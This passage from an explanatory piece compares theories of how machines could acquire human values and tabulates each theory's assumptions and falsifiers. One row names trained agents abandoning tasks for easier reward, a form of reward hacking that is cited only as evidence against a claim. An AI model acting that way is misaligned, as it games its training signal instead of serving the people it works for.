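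His method requires the machine to have a good model of what people believe and what they value in themselves, and a goal of acting on the result, but it doesn't require a humanlike value function. He assumes the goal is there, whereas Herd, Byrnes and Millidge are trying to explain how a machine could acquire it.

### What each argument depends on

These arguments make different assumptions about brains and machines, so different findings would count against them.

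| Claim | What must be true of brains | What must be true of machines | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions act as a value function | Emotions help people judge how things will turn out | A similar signal makes learning or choosing more efficient | People without emotions who judge long-term prospects normally |
| Human values are concepts with feelings attached | Feelings reflect expected reward and what people care about | Machines can infer these feelings accurately | Strong, lasting values with no matching feelings |
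| The critic contains most preferences | One critic evaluates both food and abstract ideas | The critic guides choices, and developers can interpret its inputs | Changes to the critic's estimates that leave planned choices unchanged |
| Agents need not want reward | People's goals can differ from what would reward them most | Training can produce goals other than reward | Trained agents that reliably abandon their tasks for any easier source of reward |
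| Innate drives are the source of human motives | Evolved circuits supply the rewards behind social behaviour | The same learning method can work with very different rewards | Brain-like learners that become compassionate without any social rewards |
| Culture supplies most human values | Concepts learned from others can guide behaviour without much innate reward | Training can turn knowledge of human concepts into motives | Values that stay the same however much people's cultures differ |
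| Most values depend on other values | People value most things for their consequences | Machines can infer people's beliefs and basic values | People who usually keep valuing things that no longer serve a purpose |
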